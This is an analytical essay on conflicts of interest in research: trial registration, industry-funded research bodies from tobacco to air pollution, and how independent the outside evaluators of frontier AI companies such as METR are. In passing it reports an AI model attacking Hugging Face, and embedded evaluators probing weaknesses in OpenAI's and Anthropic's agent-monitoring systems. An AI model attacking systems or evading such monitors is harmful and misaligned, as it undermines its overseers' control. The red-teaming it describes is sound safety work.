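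Disclosure can also make people trust advice less but follow it more. In one of Sah's experiments, advisers earned a reward if another person chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers did not disclose the reward, 52% of people followed their advice. When they disclosed it, people trusted the advice less, but 81% followed it, partly because they felt awkward about depriving the adviser of the money. When the disclosure came from a third party, 52% again followed the advice. Readers of a paper feel no such pressure, but a legislator who meets a lobbyist in person might.

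### How trial registration works

Disclosure lets readers know that an author had a reason to slant a study, while registration is meant to remove some of the opportunities to slant it. Suppose a company tests a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that at least one test does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that chooses its main outcome after seeing the results can therefore announce a success about 40% of the time, compared with 5% if it has to name the outcome in advance.

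American researchers register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website that Congress created in a 1997 law and that opened in 2000. They list each trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. Soon after the site opened, many leading journals began to publish only registered trials. Registration makes it easier to notice when a trial's results are never published, which helps counter the selective publication that Oostrom found.

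### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that registration works comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had.

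| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have made that measure the main outcome after seeing the data, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

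Kaplan and Irvin warn that registration may not have caused the fall, because other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less room to help. NHLBI also helped design and run nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas independent researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Since registration began at about the same time for every trial, its effect can't be separated from the effects of these changes.

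Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, so their researchers can't have registered them on the new website before starting them. Registration could still have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced how they designed the trials.

Three other explanations for the drop in successful trials are weaker. Researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Companies contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, so a withdrawal of industry money doesn't explain it either. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, but easier early targets don't fully explain the drop. Among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, successes still fell from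 seven of 14 to one of 21.

Registration, along with closer public supervision, most likely stopped researchers from choosing favorable outcomes to report. That is a larger improvement in research than anyone has shown for disclosure. But these trials were publicly funded, and Kaplan and Irvin caution that their conclusions may not apply to company-run trials. A company can register an honest plan to compare its drug with a weak rival. Kaplan and Irvin also didn't measure public trust, so we can't tell from their study whether the disappointing results made people more or less confident in medical research.

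### What AI risk researchers could register

Tests of dangerous abilities are the part of AI risk research most like a drug trial. Before testing whether a new model can break into computer networks, a company could register the model version, the tasks, the tools the model may use, how hard the testers will try to bring out its abilities, and who will score the results. It could also register the number of attempts, which is particularly important because a model that succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts will probably fail on a single try but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Without a registered plan, a company could describe the same model as harmless or alarming, depending on which suited it.

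A company could also register the threshold at which it would delay a release. It might later have a good reason to change the threshold, such as a better test showing that the old one was too strict. Registration wouldn't prevent the change, but everyone could see whether the company made it before or after learning its model's score.

Advance registration is easier to cheat in AI testing than in heart trials. A heart trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients, so a company can't easily run one in secret and register it afterwards. But a company can test a model in an afternoon, look at the result and then register a plan that the model is sure to pass. To prevent this, an outside body would have to receive the plan before the testers got access to the finished model. The outside body could keep the plan sealed until release if the details would help attackers or competitors.

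Researchers can also register forecasts of events that people can check. A researcher could record an 80% probability that AI will have carried out a certain kind of cyberattack by the end of 2027, along with the rules for deciding whether it has. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers could see whether events the researcher rated at 80% happened about 80% of the time. They would then have evidence of the researcher's judgement that doesn't depend on who pays the researcher.

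Checking registered forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to check if it happened, and survival is weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 0%, and a reader thinks each equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, the reader's confidence in the second person should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because the first person also expected to survive.

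Researchers can't register a study of something they don't expect to find. Nobody could have filed a plan in advance to study the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, but it would be foolish to ignore the incident for that reason. Researchers can label such a discovery as unplanned, then register a follow-up test to find out how often it happens. Philosophical arguments don't need registering because they have no data from which to pick a convenient result, though an author who reviews the evidence could register which studies the review will include.

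Registration also can't make a company study an unwelcome question if the company decides what to study. An AI company could honestly register and publish every test of whether its model helps hackers, and never study whether the model makes its users dependent on it.

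## Can research paid for by an industry be made trustworthy?

Industry-funded research can probably be made trustworthy, but only one of the best-documented attempts clearly succeeded. Disclosure and registration leave a company in control of its research money. A safeguard that goes further is to give the money to an intermediary funder, which decides independently of the industry which research to support. Some such funders have been fronts for the industry, and outsiders couldn't easily tell.

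### The tobacco companies' research council

Soon after cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953, they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations expert John W. Hill had convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it. The executives told the public that the committee would pay for independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer.

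The council had a Scientific Advisory Board of respected researchers, as a real intermediary funder would, but some projects never went before it. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero draws on internal company documents to describe how tobacco industry lawyers were directly responsible for many of the council's funding decisions from 1966 on. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects", and lawyers helped design the studies and spread the results. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote to the company's chairman that the council had started as "a public relations effort". He added that some special projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who could testify for the industry.

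Three tobacco companies founded a similar body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988. Its scientific advisers chose some projects, and a board of tobacco executives chose others. From 1989 to 1993, the advisers' projects received $11.2 million, and 70% of those projects were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. The executives' projects received $4 million, and almost two-thirds were about second-hand smoke. Most of the executives' projects measured how much smoke people breathed rather than how it affected their health. Those measurements could help the industry argue that people breathed too little smoke for it to matter.

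The advisers' projects may have been good science, but Bero suggests that the industry paid for them to gain credibility and divert attention from cigarettes.

Bero also describes a scientist who was able to expose a misleading paper because he had kept the raw data. A tobacco industry law firm managed a study of Japanese couples that was meant to support the industry's criticism of an influential 1981 paper on second-hand smoke. P. N. Lee, the industry consultant whose book on passive smoking Law had criticised, published the results in 1995 as the sole author. One of the Japanese researchers, E. Yano, hadn't known about the paper. When he found out, he went back to the data and reported that Lee had left out results that didn't support the industry's argument, and the full data led to a different conclusion.

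A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the council, along with the Center for Indoor Air Research and the industry's trade association, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. In 2006 a federal court banned American tobacco companies from re-creating them. The court found that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", in a passage reproduced in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*.

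### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International was not bound by the American rulings, and in September 2017 it launched a research body called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first head, Derek Yach, had once run the World Health Organization's (WHO) work against tobacco. The company promised the foundation $80 million a year for 12 years, according to *Heated tobacco products*. Such a long commitment can protect researchers, because the funder can't easily punish them for one unfavorable result.

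But *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) found that the original agreement tied the money to research on "tobacco harm reduction", which means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. Philip Morris, which sells such products, had therefore settled the subject before any scientist applied for a grant, and research on higher taxes or advertising bans fell outside it. In 2020 the two sides also changed the agreement's description of the foundation from "free from influence" to "free from improper influence", and added that it could exchange information with the company.

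Legg and colleagues followed the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 documents. They compared its activities with a list of tactics that industries have used to influence science, and found many matches. But two of the researchers had helped write the list, and the team didn't apply it to any other foundation, so we can't tell how many matches an ordinary charity would have. Their evidence about one journal is stronger. The journal published nine articles by the foundation's staff and grantees in a special issue, and both the editor-in-chief and the guest editor had undeclared financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached a notice of concern to all nine articles.

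Most of the public health world had rejected the foundation long before then. In January 2018 the deans of 17 North American schools of public health announced that their schools would not work with it. The WHO refused to work with it in 2017 and again in 2019, when its head urged governments to do the same, as *Public health round-up* reports. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the rejection entirely to the foundation's funding and closeness to the industry, not to what it argued for.

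That was a sensible precaution against an industry with this record, but some of the foundation's research could be right. If e-cigarettes help people stop smoking, a health official who ignores every study the foundation paid for may miss good evidence.

### The alcohol trial

An industry can also influence research that a public agency runs. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial to test whether one alcoholic drink a day protects against heart disease and diabetes. It planned to randomly assign 7,800 people to drink or abstain. Five alcohol companies, including Heineken and Diageo, had agreed to give $67.7 million, and the NIH's alcohol institute was to provide $20 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018).

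The trial was meant to be protected from its funders' influence. The companies gave their money to a separate charity, the Foundation for the NIH, and the NIH was supposed to choose the researchers by open competition. But in March 2018 the New York Times reported that officials and scientists had met the companies in 2013 and 2014 to ask for support. *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (Begley and Joseph, 2018) says that scientists had told alcohol executives the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe".

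An NIH working group found that senior staff at the alcohol institute had hidden these contacts from colleagues and from the foundation that was supposed to handle the money. MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies* reports that when one colleague began asking questions, a senior official wrote that "we can't keep him totally in the dark". Kenneth Mukamal, the scientist who eventually led the trial, had been in such close contact with the institute that other applicants had no fair chance.

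The group also criticised the trial's design, which registration would not have fixed. The trial had too few patients and would not follow them for long enough, so it "could show benefits while missing harms". For example, a cancer that takes 20 years to develop wouldn't appear in a much shorter trial.

The NIH stopped the trial in June 2018, after 105 people had enrolled. MPR News' *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018) reports that the agency's director, Francis Collins, doubted the results could ever be credible enough to influence anybody's decisions. Whether or not moderate drinking protects the heart, this trial could no longer have persuaded people. The case also suggests that public money is not a sure remedy, because the officials who should have kept the industry at a distance wanted the trial so much that they sought industry funding for it.

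### How the Health Effects Institute works

The best example of success comes from air pollution research. In the 1970s American car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed about the health science behind new limits on exhaust fumes. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit, to produce research that both sides could accept. Its president, Greenbaum, described the design to Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012).

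The EPA and the industry each pay about half of the Health Effects Institute's core budget. The EPA's share was $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The EPA's head and the industry must both agree to the board's members, and nobody who currently works for a sponsor can serve on the board or on the two committees of scientists below it. One committee runs open competitions for grants and oversees the studies. The other takes no part in a study until it is finished, then reviews it and writes a commentary, which the institute publishes alongside the results.

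The institute publishes all results, including those that show no effect. Its contracts let it demand the underlying data from any study it pays for. It takes no position on policy, so a car maker can accept a finding about exhaust without endorsing a new rule.

The sponsors advise on priorities for each five-year plan but take no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies, according to a presentation by Greenbaum, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. That gives the car makers some influence over topics, as Philip Morris had over its foundation's topics, but the EPA has the same influence and usually wants different things. If the car makers would rather nobody studied diesel exhaust, the EPA can ask for that research, and the institute has reviewed the research on diesel.

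The institute checks whether a scientist has a real and current conflict of interest, and does not exclude everyone who has ever taken industry money. Greenbaum argued that such a blanket rule would be a "strait jacket", because some of the best experts have had several kinds of sponsor.

Most of this description comes from the institute itself, which has an interest in presenting its design as a success. The institute was also slow to produce research. When the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined it in 1986 for *Air Quality Standards*, it had completed only four of its projects. Its reputation rests largely on a dispute that began a decade later.

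### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993 researchers at Harvard published a study of 8,111 adults in six American cities, whom they had followed for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The difference seemed to be linked to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel. A much larger study, using data from the American Cancer Society, reached a similar conclusion in 1995.

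The EPA used both studies in 1997 to justify the first national limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress attacked the methods, and some demanded that the researchers publish data the government had helped pay for. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and would break that promise by releasing the data, but if it refused, critics could say it had something to hide.

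Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to a team chosen by the institute. The EPA, Congress and industry also wanted a reanalysis, according to DieselNet. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), published by the institute, describes how its board appointed a panel of experts, which held a competition and picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory group that included interested parties suggested questions at the start. A separate panel reviewed the finished work, and the original researchers published their comments in the same volume.

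Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records for mistakes and repeated the original calculations.

| Study | People followed | Extra deaths in the most polluted city, original result | Extra deaths, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 8,111 | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 | 17% | 18% |

The team found a few coding errors, which made little difference. It then tested whether the result held up when the data were analyzed differently. It added factors that the first researchers had left out, such as marital status and exercise, and used different statistical models. It also tested whether characteristics of the cities, such as income, the number of hospital beds and the hardness of the water, could explain the difference in death rates. In almost every analysis, people in more polluted cities still died sooner.

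Some results were less convenient for the EPA. The link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, and also when they allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. The link was stronger among people who hadn't finished high school, and nobody had explained why. The reviewers warned that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution causes deaths, and they agreed with the team that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The institute published all of this, which should make its main finding more believable.

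### Who accepted the result

What the parties did after the reanalysis is better evidence of its credibility than the Health Effects Institute's own claim, in its *Annual Report 2025*, that it "was applauded as a landmark independent review". The EPA continued to rely on the two studies, and in 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the limits on fine particles. Ford, General Motors, Toyota and many other car makers still sponsor the institute, and ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute support it too. These sponsors would probably have left by now if they thought the institute had cheated them in 2000. Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI risk research, also supports the institute's work outside the United States.

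Scientific debate continued after the reanalysis. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, Laden and colleagues, 2012) added 11 years of data to the Six Cities study, partly because people still questioned whether the results depended on the choice of statistical model. That was an ordinary scientific argument, much narrower than the suspicion that Harvard was hiding something.

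The political argument over the data resumed in 2013, when Lamar Smith, the Republican chair of the House science committee, subpoenaed the EPA for the raw data from both studies. House Republicans then passed several bills to stop the EPA from relying on research whose data weren't public, but none passed the Senate. The EPA under Donald Trump proposed a similar rule in 2018. The milder version it completed in January 2021 would have given less weight to studies with unavailable data, but a federal court struck it down within a month.

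Supporters of these measures were right that people should be able to check the science behind expensive laws, but independent scientists had already checked this science, with full access to the data, and found it sound. Publishing the records could have identified people who had been promised privacy, and a strict rule would have excluded many health studies for the same reason. Legg and colleagues' list of industry tactics includes obtaining and reanalysing raw data from unwelcome research. Krewski's team did this too, but its reanalysis was a safeguard because neither the accusers nor the accused chose the team or controlled what it published.

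The episode also shows that winning over some opponents doesn't win over others. The car makers and the EPA of 1998 were willing to let a third party settle the question, but Smith and his allies had not agreed to this, so the reanalysis from 2000 didn't bind them.

### The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gets its money from governments. But its authors have outside jobs and consultancies, and for more than 20 years it had no conflict-of-interest policy. In 2010 critics attacked it for wrongly stating that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and questioned its chair's advisory work for companies. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures that year and recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC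 adopted in May 2011.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy requires leaders and authors to declare their interests before they are appointed. It treats strong opinions as a separate problem from conflicts of interest. An author can hold firm views about climate policy, and the IPCC is supposed to balance those views by choosing other authors who disagree.

A dispute tested this distinction within weeks. The IPCC publicised a report with the claim that renewable sources could provide close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from a scenario co-written by a Greenpeace employee who was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it. Some critics accepted mainstream climate science and objected only to letting him assess his own work. The case shows that campaigners can have conflicts of interest as well as companies, but it doesn't show that the policy failed, because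 the IPCC had appointed him before the policy existed.

There is little evidence that the policy increased trust, and nobody seems to have isolated its effect on public opinion. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans trusted climate scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. A gap that large probably has more to do with politics than with declaration forms, which few people have heard of. The policy may still have improved the reports by keeping some people away from subjects in which they had a stake.

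### A compulsory levy

A company that funds research voluntarily can stop, but a government can remove that threat by making the whole industry pay. Gambling companies in Britain used to choose how much to donate to research, prevention and treatment, and some gave token amounts. In April 2025 the government replaced this system with a compulsory levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of what companies keep after paying out winnings. Online casinos and bookmakers pay the top rate. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year and set aside a fifth for research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, distributes the research money.

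Under these rules, an online casino that keeps £500 million a year pays £5.5 million, of which £1.1 million goes to research. The casino has to keep paying even if a study finds that its games are addictive, and it has no say in who gets the next grant.

The levy's research budget still grows when gamblers lose more, and the government isn't neutral because it earns tax from gambling. Gambling companies also hold the records of who bets what, and paying the levy doesn't oblige them to share these. The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether it has produced better research or more trust.

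Some people have proposed pooled funding for evaluating AI models. Anthropic's revenue is large enough that a levy at the British rates could raise a lot of money for these evaluations.

### What separates success from failure

Five features seem to matter in these cases.

| Feature | Tobacco council | Smoke-Free World | Alcohol trial | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry kept out of the choice of topics | No | No | No | Mostly |
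| Researchers free to publish | Doubtful, since lawyers helped spread results | Yes, it seems, within the agreed topic | Never tested | Yes |
| Independent access to raw data | No sign of it | Not known | Never tested | Yes |
| Paymasters with opposed interests | No | No | No | Yes |
| Acceptance by opponents | No | No | No | Mostly |

The most consistent difference is who controlled the topics. In all three failures, the industry, or people trying to please it, had shaped the question before independent scientists got involved. Freedom to publish is not enough without independent control of topics. The foundation's grantees published plenty, but nearly all of it was on the subject Philip Morris had picked.

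Having several funders makes research more trustworthy only if they want different things. Several companies paid for the tobacco council, but they all wanted to sell cigarettes. The alcohol trial had both public and industry money, but the officials in charge of the public money hoped for the same result as the brewers. At the Health Effects Institute, a study that unfairly favoured one side would have angered the other, which paid half the costs.

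Access to raw data did the most to settle the Six Cities dispute, and it also exposed Lee's paper. Such access wouldn't have saved the alcohol trial, whose data could have been accurate and still missed the harms. Acceptance by opponents is partly a result of the other four features, so listing it as a cause is odd. But an institute can seek that acceptance from the start. The Health Effects Institute did so by letting both sides approve its board, whereas Philip Morris asked for the WHO's cooperation only after setting the terms.

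Four cases are too few to prove much. The one success has all five features, so we can't tell which ones were necessary. The IPCC and the gambling levy don't help, because nobody has measured how either affected trust. The cases are also unusually famous. Historians know about the tobacco council because courts released its documents, and lesser-known intermediary funders may have worked well or failed unnoticed.

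The car makers may also have had a better reason to cooperate. The EPA was already regulating exhaust, and the companies would have to redesign their engines to meet its limits, so they gained from research that the EPA would believe. Cigarette companies gained from every year that the harm from smoking remained in dispute. An AI company that expects strict rules soon is more like the car makers, while one that expects to avoid them has less reason to pay for research whose results it can't control.

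## How independent are the evaluators of frontier AI?

Very few people can examine a frontier AI company's unreleased models, so the public depends on a small number of outside evaluators. Even evaluators who refuse the companies' money need access from them, and many share donors, friends or former employers with the companies' staff. Evaluators have also published findings unfavorable to the companies.

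### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also worked at OpenAI.

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little by advising the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

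METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. That rule has started to matter because Anthropic's employees are about to become some of the field's largest donors. But the rule, as METR states it, doesn't cover investors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

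METR accepts free tokens from AI companies, which normally charge for use of their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Thorough testing requires using a model a lot, so some free use is reasonable. But METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, and if it had to buy them, it would have less money for everything else. METR describes the amount as "significant" but doesn't say what it is worth.

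METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the test METR gives its staff, in which they write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether, if METR published them, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. It's a good test because it focuses on circumstances rather than motives. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what the reasonable person would think.

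METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", a statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). It works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees.

### Evaluators inside the companies

When METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to publish what it found. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised a much more ambitious arrangement at Anthropic, in which outside assessors called embedded evaluators would work inside the company, with access close to an employee's, and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

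Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) argued that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would see the material and report their conclusions. It said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

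*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives METR's six staff employee-level access, with no veto over publishing risk analysis"; 春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. The company can still demand redactions. In an assessment METR carried out in autumn 2026, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, though METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR could therefore publish its conclusions, but readers might not see all the evidence for them.

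OpenAI has made similar arrangements on a smaller scale. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company attacking the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and found weaknesses there too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire, an interpretability research company, would be an embedded assessor.

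### Accenture

Accenture, a consulting firm that also does a lot of business with Anthropic, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Its staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet.

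Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would be criticising a product their colleagues help clients install.

The evaluation fee alone is unlikely to make Accenture dependent on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The consulting work built around Claude could be worth far more. American accounting firms had the same problem when they sold consulting to companies they audited. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many of those services to audit clients. Nobody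 has made such a rule for AI evaluators, and Stanciuc points out that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the flaw rather than leaving it for journalists to find. But the admission doesn't make Accenture's reports more reliable, and the coin-jar experiments are a reason to stay cautious after a disclosure.

### Pooled funding

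Under a plan published by Tech Policy Press, frontier companies would pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. The plan is inspired by TÜV, the German inspection associations that began by checking steam boilers in the nineteenth century.

An evaluator paid from a fund pooled by several AI companies could criticise Anthropic without immediately losing its income. Pooling gives less protection against interests that all the companies share. Tobacco companies also pooled money for research, and they all had an interest in playing down the harms of smoking. AI companies are fiercer rivals than tobacco companies were, and OpenAI might welcome a harsh report on Anthropic, but neither wants evaluators who recommend year-long delays. People whom the companies didn't choose would have to control the fund, as the Environmental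 Protection Agency partly does at the Health Effects Institute.

Cost is not an obstacle to funding evaluators through a levy or a voluntary fund. The $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months equals about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A compulsory levy at the top British gambling rate of 1.1% would have raised $179 million from Anthropic alone in those six months. Companies couldn't choose to stop paying a levy, as they could with a voluntary fund. Neither arrangement would give evaluators a right of access to the companies.

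### Shared donors and former employers

Gyges answers "No" to the question in the title of the September post, arguing that METR isn't independent and has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail that standard. METR has disclosed strong social ties, which supports the general point, though the disclosure doesn't specify who has ties to whom. Gyges proposes that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This would be cheap, and METR would no longer be the only judge of what a reasonable person would think of those conflicts.

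Gyges also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was part of it. METR's recent income included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, the research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. METR lists neither Coefficient nor RAND among the supporters on its website, though it adds that there are "many others". If the $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments, it makes up about a seventh of the total, which is too little to control METR but enough to make the omission worth correcting.

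Bak-Coleman, who led the study of hidden company ties in social media research, makes a broader version of this criticism. His November post examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations, including METR, that had just called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He finds that the same donors fund many of the members and that people have moved between companies, charities and evaluators. For instance, Amodei hired Page Hedley at OpenAI in 2017, and Hedley later worked for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and now runs Guidelight, a member organisation.

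Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator were "Cleaner Futures". Most would be suspicious, but the Health Effects Institute takes money from ExxonMobil and has kept the trust of most parties to its disputes. Its other main sponsor is a regulator with different interests. As far as the map shows, the Forum's members have no similar balance of sponsors. The map can't show whether a shared donor made any evaluation more lenient, and Bak-Coleman says his argument is about structure and public trust, not individual intentions.

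The movement of staff has an innocent explanation, since people mostly learn how frontier models are built by working for the companies that build them. An evaluator that hired nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic might not know which questions to ask. Evaluators therefore have good reason to hire such people, and to keep them off assessments of their former employer for a few years.

### Staff numbers and future access

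The complaint that evaluators have too few staff is largely correct. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has roughly 5,300. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. A team that small can check some of a company's important claims but can't supervise the company.

METR's Ajeya Cotra comes close to conceding this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity nine days after Gyges, Cotra worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was "putting the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra wasn't replying to Gyges, and does think outside groups should aim to verify and audit.

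Gyges is therefore most persuasive about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal powers, whereas METR can only publish. Gyges goes further and says the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. This claim is harder to reconcile with Amodei's call in November for a law requiring frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, since a company that wanted to avoid oversight would have little reason to ask for such a law.

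Evaluators' dependence on future access is probably the hardest problem to answer, because refusing money doesn't solve it. When Robert Winkle found signs that heart drugs were killing people, the manufacturers cancelled his contracts. Anthropic could cancel METR's access just as easily. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR acknowledged in its November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A legal right of access would help in a way that no internal policy can.

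### The AEF-1 standard

After Bak-Coleman's November post, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum pointed him to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. On 3 December he published a second post, arguing that the standard had many gaps. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the medical journal editors' policy is about one, and he found that it made no use of decades of research on conflicts of interest.

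AEF-1's checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company being tested or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist question, but disclosed the talks and the offer in the same report, following AEF-1's general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts. It also had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A less candid evaluator could use the gap in the checklist to conceal a similar conflict. A stricter standard would have required METR to remove the person from the assessment when the talks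 began.

Bak-Coleman also cites two people who worked with OpenAI before helping to evaluate the company or its models. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. The report covered OpenAI, but its checklist omits his earlier job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to its safety document on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, another evaluator. A former employee may feel loyal to a company or resent it, and readers should know about the tie either way.

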